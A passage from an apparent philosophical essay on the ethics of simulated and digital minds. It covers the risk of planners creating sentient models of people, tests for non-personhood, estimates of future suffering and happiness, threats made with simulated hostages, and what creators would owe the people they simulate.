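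People might choose simulation for humane reasons. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* lists lower risk to the outside world among the advantages of testing things in simulation. But testing a weapon on simulated soldiers would still hurt someone if those soldiers were sentient.

### One offer, ten thousand times

Suppose a planner wants to buy a fuel depot from a man called Idris and needs to know how he will respond to an offer. It improves its model in five stages, and becomes more accurate each time:

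| Stage | What the planner runs | Correct predictions | Might it be a moral patient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Records of 500 other owners who received similar offers | 60% | No |
| 2 | A formula that uses his age, debts and past contracts | 75% | No |
| 3 | A list of his beliefs and wants, with rules for how he acts on them | 85% | Only if representing a man's desires amounts to having them |
| 4 | A model that reads the offer, recalls earlier deals, worries and decides | 95% | Possibly |
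| 5 | An emulation made from a scan of his brain | 97% | Yes, if emulations are sentient |

A moral patient might first appear at stage 4. Bostrom's assumption that copying a brain neuron by neuron is enough for experience covers stage 5, but it leaves open how much less detail would be enough. The planner might reduce Idris's eyesight to a simple formula and still reproduce his fear in full. It has no reason to notice when this happens, because it measures only the model's accuracy, and a rise from 85 to 95 per cent does not show whether the model now reproduces his fear.

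To build the stage 4 model, the planner tries 300 versions of Idris and checks each against 40 of his past decisions. One version is too cautious and another too proud. The planner keeps the best and deletes the other 299. Yudkowsky worries about such hypotheses, which he describes as people "who die when they are disproven."

The planner then uses the best version to test 50 offers. It does not know what kind of morning Idris will have had, so it tests each offer on 200 possible mornings, which makes 10,000 runs. If each run lasts a simulated hour, the models live through more than a year in total. Five of the offers are threats against Idris's daughter. The planner may reject all five, so that the real Idris never hears of them, but in 1,000 of the runs a model of him will have spent an hour terrified for her.

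Deleting a run at stage 5 is like ending one of Ruth's spurs, because the real Idris still has all the model's memories except those of the last hour. At stage 4, the planner has had to guess much of Idris's past, so the model might love a sister he never had. Nobody else has these invented memories, so deleting the model may end someone with no surviving counterpart, which could be a greater loss than deleting an exact model.

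None of the modelled people agreed to this, whereas a spur at least remembers agreeing. Arbital suggests storing modelled people instead of deleting them so that somebody could restart them later, which would preserve their chance of a future but not undo the fear they had already felt.

### Predicting people without creating them

Predicting a crowd accurately does not usually require a model detailed enough to be sentient, contrary to a premise of the argument for mind crime. If each of 10,000 owners has a 60 per cent chance of accepting an offer, independently of the others, about 6,000 will accept, with a typical error of only about 50. A planner buying several thousand depots can therefore do very well with stage 1. The same statistics predict Idris's own decision poorly, because a planner that guesses he will accept is wrong 40 per cent of the time.

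Even when predicting one person, a planner may gain little from an emulation. Brains are noisy, so an emulation of Idris might accept the same offer in nine runs out of ten. One run could mislead the planner, and 100 runs would estimate that rate with a typical error of three percentage points. If a formula gave 88 per cent, the planner would probably make the same decision with far less computation.

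Arbital describes another way to save computation. Instead of containing one exact person, an efficient model might record a 70 per cent chance that Idris is anxious and a 30 per cent chance that he is calm, and work out the consequences of both together. Yudkowsky replies that nobody knows whether such a model would be unconscious. Calling part of a model abstract does not remove it from the computation, and the parts still affect one another. This is a good reason not to assume that an abstract model is unconscious. But it does not show that abstract models are likely to be sentient, and one with a few dozen probabilities has very little of a brain's organisation.

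Planners can sometimes avoid simulation. Tomasik's dialogue mentions the Bellman equations, which give the best action in each situation if the planner already knows the payoffs and how likely each action is to lead to each new situation. Tomasik doubts the equations would work for very specific problems that depend on a lot of data, though he allows that his doubt may be a failure of imagination.

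Statistics and simple models would fail most often where there are no similar past cases, as with commanders' reactions to a new kind of weapon. They would also do badly in a long negotiation, where every reply depends on the ones before it, or against an opponent who has studied the planner's methods and deliberately acts out of character. These methods might therefore answer most questions but fail in wars and crises, when planners would most want accuracy. A civilisation with vast computing power would also have little reason to accept a less accurate answer just to save computation.

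### Tests for the absence of a person

Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should check its models with a nonperson predicate before running them. This is a test that classifies a program as either "definitely not a person" or "don't know".

The test may return "don't know" for a program that is not a person, but it must never clear one that is. If it returns "don't know" for a weather forecast, the planner loses some time or has to find another method. If it clears a model that is a person, the planner may create and delete that person ten thousand times. A civilisation could use several such tests together and run any program that at least one of them cleared, provided that none ever cleared a person. Simple tests could quickly clear most programs, and more complex tests could be kept for models of people.

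A test that never clears a person is easy to design, since it could return "don't know" for everything. Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Nonperson predicate*, a test that clears only rocks. A useful test must also clear enough programs to build a capable AI, including some that predict people well. Yudkowsky had no such test in 2008, and LessWrong later described him as pessimistic about finding one in time.

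One obstacle is that, as Bostrom notes, there are no generally accepted criteria for when a system has experiences. If Seth is right, a test could clear every program on an ordinary digital computer as having no experiences, but a functionalist would think this test had cleared emulations in agony. A test that was safe on every theory might clear very few programs.

"Person" may also be the wrong category to test for. A commenter on Arbital points out that the article moves between sentience, sapience and personhood. A test for persons could allow a simulation of a dog in severe pain, so a civilisation that cared about all moral patients would need a stricter test.

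The test also cannot approve programs based on their subject. A simulation of gravity seems safe, but Arbital notes that an enormous system of moving bodies could in principle work as a computer, and that computer could run a person. This would be very unlikely to happen by accident, but it becomes more likely if an AI is searching for the most accurate predictor the test will allow. If the test rejects anything that contains emulated neurons, the best remaining model of Idris might reproduce the same processes in a form the test does not recognise.

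The test might also create the people it is meant to protect. If it involves running a program to find out whether the program is conscious, any harm may already have happened by the time there is a result. Even analysing the code without running it could involve modelling a mind, so the test would need checking first, and that check would need checking too.

Yudkowsky sees the same problem in asking an AI to work out what humans would say about personhood if they could think for a thousand years, since the AI might answer by simulating them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replies that an AI would need only a basic understanding of someone's views to know that the person would object to being simulated in full, and could avoid the doubtful cases or ask about them. His reply seems right for stage 5 but less helpful for stage 4, where people would not know the answer either.

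A civilisation could instead restrict its planners to very simple models of minds, though this would put it at a disadvantage against a rival without such a rule. It could also try to make every modelled person happy, but a planner would then learn little about how Idris will behave when he is frightened, because the model of him would never be afraid.

### Victims without any discretionary computation

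Suppose a civilisation runs no discretionary simulations, but asks 10¹⁵ questions a year about how particular individuals will behave. Simpler methods answer all except one in a million. For each of the remaining billion questions, a planner runs a detailed model 10,000 times, simulating an hour each time. This makes 10¹³ runs a year, about a hundred for every human who has ever lived. At 10¹⁶ operations a second for each mind, the planet-mass computer could finish the year's work in less than a billionth of a second, so the civilisation could create all these minds without noticing any effect on its computing capacity.

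If the models of people are sentient, some of them will suffer, because the planner needs to know how people respond to bad news, threats and defeat. An admiral who asks whether a commander will surrender sees only a probability and may not realise that a mind was created to produce it, whereas people who build a simulated city know that it has inhabitants and may care how its inhabitants fare.

Competition could make the problem worse. A civilisation that put all its resources into an arms race would have no computing power left over for games or for creating happy minds, but it would have more reason than any other to simulate battles, including the people fighting in them.

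## Whether the total would be good or bad

A civilisation might use the same computers to simulate happy cities for its citizens and battles for its admirals. To judge whether the extra computing power would make the world better or worse, one has to guess how many good and bad lives it would produce and decide how much each counts.

### A formula for good and bad experience

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, calculates the moral value of an experience by multiplying three quantities:

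moral value = sentience of the agent × intensity of the emotion × duration.

He defines sentience as "morally relevant complexity of mental life" and measures it in units he calls sents. In his example, a human has 1 sent and a fly has 0.01. Intensity is how strong the agent would judge the emotion to be, compared with emotions typical for that agent. A woman who has a pain of intensity 3 for two hours undergoes 6 units of suffering. A fly with a pain of intensity 10 undergoes only 0.2 units in the same time, so thirty such flies would together suffer as much as the woman.

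A sent-year is the amount of experience a typical biological human has in a year. A civilisation that ran 10²⁴ human-like minds for a year would produce 10²⁴ sent-years. The figure includes both pleasant and painful experience, so it does not indicate whether the year was good.

Tomasik thinks that influencing a sent-year of digital experience might matter more than influencing one of ours, so he multiplies digital sent-years by a factor *T*. Some digital people might immerse themselves in very intense experiences, and a programmer could control a digital mind's feelings far more easily than anyone can control a human's. *T* might be much higher than 1 if a civilisation ran many minds to produce intense experiences, and closer to 1 if most of its simulations were for science or history.

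More intense experience makes good lives better and bad lives worse. Control gives people more power to change a life, but does not itself make the life better. So a high *T* means more is at stake, but we can't tell from it whether the total would be positive or negative.

Nobody knows how to measure sentience or intensity, and the definition of intensity works badly for designed minds. If engineers built a mind that was always euphoric, euphoria would be its typical emotion, so the formula would give it an ordinary intensity. The formula is still useful for showing what two people disagree about, such as when one thinks flies feel very little and the other thinks they feel a lot but only briefly.

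### An estimate of 70 per cent

Tomasik thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented. This estimate is his personal judgement, not derived from the formula, and it covers only suffering. He accepts that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this would make up for the suffering.

In an otherwise lifeless universe, the probability that a civilisation would cause more suffering than it prevented should be close to 100 per cent, because even a wonderful civilisation would contain some pain. Someone who expected 10²⁴ happy lives and a few headaches could therefore agree with Tomasik's estimate. A civilisation could prevent more suffering than it caused only by relieving suffering elsewhere or by keeping out colonists who would have caused more.

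The philosopher David Pearce has suggested "cosmic rescue missions" to help animals on other planets. Tomasik points out that nobody has found any such animals, that they might not be sentient, and that people might not want to pay for the missions. He would expect colonisation to increase suffering even if every planet within reach had suffering wildlife, because living things on a planet use so little of their star's energy. The Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. If a civilisation used all the Sun's light, total suffering would rise unless the new minds suffered about two billion times less per unit of energy than life on Earth does.

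Whether settlement from Earth would be the lesser evil depends on how likely aliens are to settle our region of space if we don't. Tomasik supposes that aliens would cause 1 unit of suffering there and that a civilisation with human values would cause half a unit. He also supposes an even chance that human values would not guide settlement from Earth, for example because a rogue AI had taken control, in which case it would also cause 1 unit. The expected suffering from Earth's settlement is then 0.75 units, so it would be the lesser evil only if the chance of aliens settling the region in our absence was above 75 per cent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident. He also notes that humans might create more suffering of the kind we recognise than aliens would, since humans would tend to simulate minds like their own.

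Despite his estimate, Tomasik does not recommend trying to prevent colonisation. He thinks somebody would go ahead anyway, and that people worried about suffering would achieve more by offering to cooperate in exchange for safeguards.

### Designers who want good outcomes

In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018) ask whether a future with humanity would be better than one without it. Their case for optimism starts from what powerful people and machines will want for others. These wishes might match what we would want after careful reflection, be unrelated to it, or be its exact opposite. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the exact opposite is much less likely than the alternatives, because there are so many other things to want. For example, we might come to care about the freedom of some kind of being that our descendants ignore, but our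 descendants would be unlikely to specifically want those beings to be unfree.

Most people alive today also seem to prefer that all humans and animals be happy, other things being equal, and few have a general preference for suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think most of the suffering that humans cause comes from indifference or laziness, though they admit that this is hard to quantify.

A civilisation might create many sentient minds as tools, such as robot workers or the inhabitants of scientific simulations. Designers would choose these minds for how well they did a job, so any pleasure or pain would be a side effect. Minds built to be happy, like hedonium, could produce far more welfare from the same hardware. Brauner and Grosse-Holz compare this inefficiency with that of the human body, which spends only about a fifth of its energy on the brain, and only part of that on conscious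 experience.

Suppose a unit of computing yields −1 unit of welfare when it runs tools, 1,000 when it runs minds designed for happiness, and −1,000 when it runs minds designed for misery. A civilisation with 100 units uses 1 for happy minds, 0.001 for miserable ones and the rest for tools. The happy minds contribute 1,000, the miserable ones −1 and the tools about −99, so the total is about 900. If it used only 0.05 units for happy minds, the total would be about −51. The optimistic conclusion therefore requires either that some people deliberately create happiness on a large scale or that tools do not suffer much.

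Digital tools might not suffer much, because they need not inherit the pain that evolution gave to animals. Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to think that evolution favoured intense pain, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz credit Shulman with another, based on how long experiences last. An animal moves away from whatever hurts it but keeps eating food that it enjoys. Painful events are therefore shorter on average, and have to be more intense to teach the animal as much. A designer could give a digital mind weaker pains, or find another way to teach it.

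The argument that digital minds could avoid evolved pain is strongest for minds that engineers design from scratch. A designer who copied a human brain would also copy its capacity for pain, and a simulation of evolution might produce similar pain again. Even for minds designed from scratch, the argument shows only that avoiding such pain is possible, and an engineer who cared only about performance might never check whether they had avoided it.

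Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settlement would have positive expected value on most views that judge outcomes by welfare, though not on those that give much more weight to suffering than to happiness. This is compatible with Tomasik's estimate, because settlement could have a 70 per cent chance of increasing suffering and still have positive expected value if it created enough happiness.

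### Minds as tools

The strongest evidence against the optimists is how people treat farm animals. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (s-risks are risks of suffering on a cosmic scale) notes that meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and were killing about 70 billion a year by 2020. Few people who buy the meat want the animals to suffer. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* mentions that this treatment may be a bad sign for digital minds if people see them mainly as tools.

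Brauner and Grosse-Holz treat the side effects on powerless beings as random if the beings' owners are indifferent to them. A commenter in a forum discussion of *A longtermist critique of “The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive”* replies that indifference has been overwhelmingly bad for chickens. Farmers crowd the birds together, which spreads disease, and breed them for traits that cause chronic pain. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues also reject the claim that reducing the risk of human extinction is clearly good, and describe ways its expected value could be negative.

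Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, draws a more hopeful lesson from farming. People want the taste of meat, not the suffering, so they should be glad to switch to laboratory-grown meat if it is equally good and cheaper. Settlers in space would have an extra reason to develop it, since raising cattle in a space colony is impractical.

The same reasoning could apply to digital workers. If a contented worker costs no more than a miserable one, a buyer who cares even slightly about its welfare should choose the contented one. Farmers have to pay for more space and healthier breeds, but changing a digital mind's feelings might only require editing a program. This reasoning holds only if suffering doesn't affect performance and someone can tell which worker is suffering. Shoppers can at least find out how a hen lives, but the owner of a digital worker might not know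 whether it felt anything.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) adds that there may be many more ways to produce strong suffering than to produce anything we would value highly. A good life may need several things together, such as friendship, freedom and pleasure, while severe pain alone may make a life bad. If so, creating minds without regard for their welfare would produce bad lives more often than good ones. This argument is weaker for a hedonist, who thinks pleasure alone can make a life good.

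A civilisation that discovered its mistake might stop making new minds, and some people see this as a reason to let humanity spread and decide later. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give little weight to this possibility, because the civilisations that would stop are mostly the ones that would behave well anyway. They illustrate this with invented values for the future:

| | Controlled by indifferent agents | Controlled by good agents |
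|---|---|---|
| If preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| If creating happiness also matters a great deal | −5 | 100 |

If all four cases are equally likely, the average is −3.75. Good agents who learned that preventing suffering mattered most could stop, which would change the −10 to 0 and raise the average to −1.25. The indifferent agents would carry on, so the −100 would not change.

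### One bad life in a million

A civilisation could run 10²⁴ minds on one per cent of a planet-mass computer. If only one in a million of them had a life worse than not existing, there would still be 10¹⁸ bad lives, ten million times the number of humans ever born.

Whether the civilisation should have run these minds depends on how one weighs good lives against bad ones. Say that each good life is worth 50 units of welfare and contains no suffering at all, while each bad life is worth −100 and consists of severe suffering. The main views then give these results:

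| View | Good lives | Bad lives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 5 × 10²⁵ | −10²⁰ | Good |
| Suffering counts 1,000 times as much as happiness | 5 × 10²⁵ | −10²³ | Good |
| Suffering counts a million times as much | 5 × 10²⁵ | −10²⁶ | Bad |
| No amount of happiness outweighs severe suffering | Not enough | Decisive | Bad |
| The asymmetry | 0 | −10²⁰ | Bad |

On the total view, the bad lives cancel only two millionths of the good. Many people object that a person in torment gains nothing from the happiness of strangers. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius describes a harsher version of Parfit's repugnant conclusion, which he calls the very repugnant conclusion. In it, the larger population also includes a huge number of people in torment. On the total view, this population is still better than the smaller one if enough of the others have lives barely worth living.

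Suffering-focused views give reducing suffering more weight than creating happiness, and some give it absolute priority. In the table, extra weight changes the result only once suffering counts about 500,000 times as much as happiness. The threshold is this high because the good lives contain no suffering. If each good life contained 60 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, it would still be worth 50 on the total view, but the population would come out bad if suffering counted just over six times as much as happiness. At such moderate weights, the everyday pains of the fortunate affect the result much more than the rare lives of torment. A civilisation could satisfy someone who holds this moderate view by removing most ordinary pain, even if it failed to prevent every disaster.

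One objection to giving severe suffering absolute priority is that a single tormented mind would make a civilisation of 10²⁴ happy minds worse than an empty universe. Defenders also have to explain where severe suffering begins. If there is an exact boundary, a tiny increase in pain is enough to create suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh.

According to the asymmetry, creating someone whose life contains more suffering than happiness is bad, but creating someone with a good life is at best neutral. This fits how many people think about having children. A couple who know that their child would live in constant agony should not conceive it, but a couple who would have a happy child do nothing wrong by staying childless. As DiGiovanni notes, the asymmetry doesn't imply that preventing suffering is more important than making existing people happier, so it allows a civilisation to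 use its computers to improve its citizens' lives.

In its simplest form, though, the asymmetry would count against having any children, since every child has some small chance of a terrible life. A defender can reply that good lives can offset bad ones without being a reason to create anyone. The civilisation would then be allowed to run the 10²⁴ minds but would have no duty to.

Other views fall between these. DiGiovanni describes a common opinion that each extra happy life adds less value than the last, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. Someone who holds this view might approve of creating a thousand minds if one life in a million were miserable and the rest happy, but object to creating 10²⁴ minds with the same proportion.

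### Whether size alone makes a catastrophe

Several writers argue that settling space would be a disaster in itself. Torres predicts that settlements too far apart to share a government would fight, and the political scientist Daniel Deudney warns of tyranny and of colonists who grow so different that they see one another as aliens. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, Ćirković's reply to Torres, accepts that suffering risks deserve attention but calls this picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive".

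Spreading through space would almost certainly increase suffering, because it would increase the number of beings who can suffer. Gottlieb thinks this increase would be a suffering catastrophe only if lives were much worse on the whole than they would otherwise have been, as in his example where aliens enslave all of humanity and keep everyone in nearly constant pain. He also discusses a failed attempt to settle Venus that leaves two billion people with chronic breathing problems. If their lives are still worth living, he says, the world with the settlement is better according to most reasonable moral theories.

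On his definition, the 10¹⁸ bad lives would not be a catastrophe, since nearly everyone else is happy. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a broader definition, which counts an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings as a suffering risk even in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, where only one being in ten billion is unhappy. The disagreement is partly about words. The total might be good despite the bad lives, and preventing them might still be more urgent than adding to the happy population.

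Gottlieb tentatively concludes that we should colonise space, but he is not very confident in the moral and factual assumptions behind this answer.

### Cruelty on purpose

The suffering discussed so far is mostly a side effect. DiGiovanni treats deliberate harm separately, and gives malevolent rulers and vengeful agents with powerful technology as possible causes. The optimists' point that few people want suffering for its own sake is less reassuring in this case, because a few people could cause so much of it. A sadist who controlled one billionth of a planet-mass computer could keep 10¹⁷ minds in agony, a million times the number of humans who have ever lived. He could also design them to feel pain more intensely than any human can.

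Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect people who want happiness to use many more resources than people who want suffering. If happiness and agony take about the same resources to produce, this difference would make the total positive on the total view. That would not satisfy someone who accepts the asymmetry, or someone who thinks a sadist's victims have been wronged in a way that nobody else's pleasure can put right.

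Punishment may be more dangerous than sadism, because decent people often support it. Death limits how long a human prisoner can suffer, but a jailer could run a digital prisoner for as long as the computers lasted. He could also speed the prisoner up and fit a thousand-year sentence into one calendar year. Some people believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and they might count some of this suffering as good. Most of them also believe a punishment should be in proportion to the crime, which would rule out a sentence of a million years for anything one person could do to another. The jailer could also make a thousand copies of a murderer and punish them all, which would make the total punishment a thousand times as great for the same murder.

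Threats could lead to suffering even if nobody was sadistic or vengeful. The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that in a conflict, an indifferent group could extort a compassionate one by threatening to cause suffering. Suppose an indifferent ruler threatens to torture 10¹⁵ simulated people unless a compassionate neighbour gives up a star. He has no other use for the hostages and chooses this threat only because his neighbour cares about them.

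If the ruler values the star at 100 units and would lose 1 unit by carrying out the threat, he gains on average by making it whenever the neighbour has more than about a 1 per cent chance of giving in, even if he always carries out a threat she refuses. The neighbour could discourage him by making it almost certain that she would never give in, but if he misjudged her and made the threat anyway, she would have to let the hostages suffer. The ruler could also bluff by showing her imitations that only seemed to be in pain, and she might have no way to tell.

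Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect such threats to use few resources, because both sides lose from such conflicts and would gain by settling. They may be right about the share of resources, but the hostages in this example would take up only a hundred-billionth of a planet-mass computer.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Gottlieb separates empirical from moral disagreement using two ratios from the researcher David Althaus. The empirical one is the ratio of good to bad that a person expects in the future. The moral one is the ratio of good to bad that the person thinks is needed for the good to make up for the bad. Someone who expects a thousand times as much happiness as suffering, and thinks ten times as much would be enough, should expect the total to be good.

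People can find their moral ratio by imagining a world in which a hundred people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, then asking how many people the utopia would need before they would be willing to create that world. An answer of 10,000 implies a ratio of about a hundred to one. Someone who would refuse no matter how large the utopia was has no finite ratio, so no forecast of happiness could change their mind.

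The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that some prominent effective altruists expected a million times as much happiness as suffering, and argues that this is far too confident given how little anyone knows about the distant future. It thinks the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is above one, perhaps well above, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures that contain an enormous amount of it. For instance, a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 90 per cent chance of one worth −10 have an expected value of 91, although the future will probably be bad. People who agree on these numbers could still disagree about whether to take the gamble.

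Many of the other disputes are empirical, at least in principle, such as how much computing a civilisation would spend on tools, whether pain makes a worker perform better, and how often rulers would be cruel. Whether happy lives are worth creating and whether anyone deserves to suffer are moral questions, and knowing more about future civilisations would not settle them.

Deciding how much each mind counts involves both facts and moral judgment. Brauner and Grosse-Holz built a rough model of a future in which humans much like us spread through space with their animals. When they weighted each being by its number of neurons, total welfare was positive, mainly because of happy humans. When they used the square root of that number, it was negative, mainly because of suffering wild animals. A creature with a millionth of our neurons counts for a millionth as much as a human under the first rule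 and a thousandth as much under the second. Neuron counts alone do not show which rule is right.

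## What creators would owe and how it could be enforced

Anyone who starts a populated simulation has to act before knowing whether its inhabitants will be sentient and how well their lives will go. Suppose an owner wants to run the harbour town from the earlier example, with four hundred people like Mara the innkeeper. He thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they will be sentient. If they are, he expects one in twenty to have a bad life. The expected number of people with bad lives is therefore two.

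On the total view, the chance of sentience scales the expected value of good and bad lives equally, so it can't change whether the town's expected welfare is positive. If each good life is worth 50 units and each bad one −100, expected welfare is positive whenever fewer than a third of the lives are bad. The chance of sentience matters only when the owner compares the inhabitants' welfare with something else, such as the resources needed to protect them. On the asymmetry, good lives are no reason to create anyone, so the inhabitants' welfare counts only as an expected harm of 200 units. A lower chance of sentience would reduce that harm but not eliminate it.

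### Whether to create anyone

Bostrom compares careless creators to two pest exterminators who have sealed a building and are about to release the gas. One hears what might be knocking. The other asks whether it could have been the wind and, when his colleague is not sure, tells him to start. Checking would take a few minutes and might save a life. Bostrom suggests that research on digital minds might follow rules like those for animal experiments, under which scientists are expected to replace animals where they can, use fewer of them and reduce their pain.

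In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) advise a stricter rule, which is not to create an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve the moral consideration that a human does. Otherwise people face a bad choice whenever its interests conflict with those of humans. If firefighters can save either five humans or six such robots, saving the robots may mean letting five people die for six machines that feel nothing, while saving the humans may mean letting six robots burn that should have counted as people.

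This rule comes close to a ban on sophisticated digital minds, because nearly all of them are doubtful cases as long as experts disagree about consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that it might be quite restrictive, but reply that creating such minds is usually optional, since nothing terrible is likely to happen if nobody does it. A total utilitarian with a star's worth of idle computers would disagree, because she counts the good lives that nobody creates as a loss.

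### More than strangers owe

Once the inhabitants exist, their creator may owe them more than he owes other people. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, begin with the principle that if one being deserves more consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. They think that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way, and so would deserve similar consideration. Having a maker is not a relevant difference, because only a being's psychology and social relationships bear on its moral status.

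Someone who deliberately brings a person into existence, and chooses what that person will be like, becomes responsible for how the person fares. A father has to feed his own daughter even though he does not have to feed every hungry child. Schwitzgebel and Garza think the closest comparison for a simulated world may be a god and its creatures, because the operator has so much control over the inhabitants. Such an operator would probably have to prevent needless suffering among them. *The Ethics of Life as It Could Be* (Witkowski and Schwitzgebel, 2024) extends the argument to artificial life, where a creator's duties might resemble an owner's to a pet or a parent's to a child.

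An owner might claim instead that his creations are in his debt. In one of Schwitzgebel and Garza's examples, a man builds a robot with a human-like mind for $1,000 and pays $10 a month to maintain it. After two years he would rather spend the money on a magazine subscription. When the robot objects, he calls it ungrateful, since he would never have built it if he had expected to pay for ever. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare him with a couple who kill their son painlessly on his ninth birthday because they want to buy a boat. Nobody would excuse the parents on the grounds that the boy had a happy life and that they would not have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

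A better objection is that parents owe so much because children are helpless. A designer who created a capable adult, with money, skills and freedom, might owe her little more than a fair start. Schwitzgebel and Garza allow for this in saying that a creator must support the new being or at least send it out with a reasonable chance of a satisfactory life. The objection doesn't reduce what the owner of the harbour town owes Mara, because she needs his computer for every second of her life.

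A strict utilitarian would deny that creators have special duties to the people they create, and would move computing from those people to strangers whenever the strangers would benefit even slightly more. Bostrom and Shulman note that many moral theories give a parent two reasons not to harm a child: the child's own moral status and the parent's relationship to the child. An operator with 10²⁰ inhabitants could hardly have an affectionate relationship with them, but software could provide most of their care. If it could not, that would be a reason to create fewer people.

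### Conditions, knowledge, complaints and exits

An operator could make Mara's town much safer than any real one. Karnofsky writes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that a virtual environment could make violence impossible by never transmitting the signals for a punch or a shot. The program would need to tell an assault from a boxing match, perhaps by asking both people beforehand. Hunger and disease would be easier to remove, since hardly anyone would choose them.

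It is less obvious whether the operator should tell Mara that she lives in a simulation. The news might spoil a life she enjoys. But if she doesn't know that there is an operator, she can't complain to him or ask to leave, so her other protections depend on her being told. He could tell only people who sincerely ask, but someone who has never imagined a computer would not know what to ask. A historian who wants an accurate replay of medieval Florence with sentient inhabitants would have to keep them ignorant, because citizens who knew about the computer would behave differently.

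The operator could watch for distress without waiting for complaints, since he can read the state of every brain. His program might alert him whenever anyone's pain passed a certain level, but it would miss whatever he had not thought to measure, and he would be judging his own conduct. Inhabitants would be safer if their complaints went to someone outside the simulation whom he did not control.

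The outsider might still misjudge the inhabitants. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe ASIMO, a small humanoid robot that Schwitzgebel saw dance and kick footballs at Disneyland. He found it so charming that he would have been reluctant to shoot it, though he assumes it had no more feelings than a laptop. A sentient inhabitant whose complaints reached the outside as rows of text might get less sympathy than ASIMO did. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose designing artificial minds, and the ways people meet them, so that ordinary users' feelings match what the minds really are.

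To leave the simulation and survive, Mara would need a place in another simulated world or a robot body, as well as a guaranteed supply of computing. The operator also must not edit her so that she never wants to leave. If most of her neighbours left, he could replace them with imitations that felt nothing, instead of keeping people there to keep the world populated.

### Minds built to enjoy serving

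A designer could avoid most complaints by creating people who love what he wants them to do. Schwitzgebel and Garza discuss four such minds, each with roughly human abilities:

- A talking cow, borrowed from Douglas Adams, whose ambition is to become a diner's steak.
- Robo-Jeeves, a butler who shares all his owner's opinions and would be miserable for ever to give him an ounce more joy.
- Disposable Comrade, a soldier who jumps in front of a truck if it has a 5 per cent chance of killing a human in the platoon.
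- Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose first act is a three-day dive into the Sun to collect data, ending in ecstasy.

The philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating artificial servants who enjoy their work and would still want it after careful reflection. This should satisfy both utilitarians, because the servants are happy, and people who care about autonomy, because the servants choose their lives.

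Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that the cow lacks self-respect, because she is the diners' equal but treats her life as less important than their dinner. They blame whoever made her think so. Jeeves's desires also depend on his owner's in a way that keeps him from thinking for himself. If the owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, Jeeves has to adopt the same circular preferences. They conclude that designers should give human-like minds a proper sense of their own worth.

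Sun Probe is harder to criticise, because a human scientist might reasonably die for important discoveries. Schwitzgebel and Garza compare it with Second Probe, which grows up with robot parents, goes to school, meets other ways of life and eventually chooses the same mission. The two could be identical at launch except for their memories, but Second Probe's choice is more fully its own because it had time to question its values. Human-like minds should therefore get a long time to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

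Defenders of contented servants can answer that nobody chooses the values they start with. Natural selection made many parents willing to die for their children, and a mother does not lack self-respect just because she never chose to feel this way. If people can get good values from natural selection without choosing them, it is hard to see why an AI can't get them from an engineer. Bostrom and Shulman also say that designing an AI to have particular motives is not generally wrong. A period of exploration would not settle much either. Engineers could test a thousand versions of Jeeves, let each travel for ten years and sell only the version whose copies always came back. Every copy would have had the chance to leave, but the engineers would still have chosen the result.

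This answer rebuts the claim that a designer always wrongs a mind by making it devoted to something, and it may be enough to defend the creation of Sun Probe. It is a weaker defence of creating Jeeves, because the man he serves paid the people who designed him, whereas a child does not install the mother's devotion it benefits from. Jeeves would also accept endless misery for a trivial benefit to his owner, which puts him in danger on any view that counts his welfare.

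Consent offers little protection in a market for copies. If one applicant in a million would work without pay, an employer can copy her a billion times, and then nearly every worker will have agreed to those terms. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that informed consent is necessary but not enough. They add that nobody should create a mind that is likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

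### Stopping, pausing and rewinding a world

Game companies close virtual worlds when too few people pay to play. Richard Bartle, who wrote the early multiplayer game *MUD* with Roy Trubshaw in 1978, argued in *Pitfalls of Virtual Property* (2004) that giving players legal ownership of virtual goods could make it hard for a company to change or close its world. His later book *How to Be a God* (2022) compares the designers of virtual worlds to gods and considers characters who can think for themselves. Such characters would lose everything when their world closed, whereas players lose virtual goods and go on with their lives.

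If Mara and her neighbours are sentient people with plans, deleting their town kills four hundred people. Doing it painlessly makes no difference, just as it made none for the nine-year-old boy. They have no copies whose survival might make the loss smaller.

Pausing the town is different because nobody inside would notice. Mara could begin a sentence, stop for a thousand years and finish it. The pause does her no harm if somebody restarts the computer, but if nobody does, it has the same result as deletion. If an archive has a 1 per cent chance of being lost each century, its chance of lasting ten thousand years is only about 37 per cent, so an operator who promises to restart the town then is taking a serious risk with its inhabitants' lives. Still, a saved state uses almost no computation, so a rich civilisation would rarely have a good excuse for deleting one. Bostrom and Shulman suggest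 saving the states of early AIs for a similar reason, so that people could later compensate them for restrictions that had been necessary for safety.

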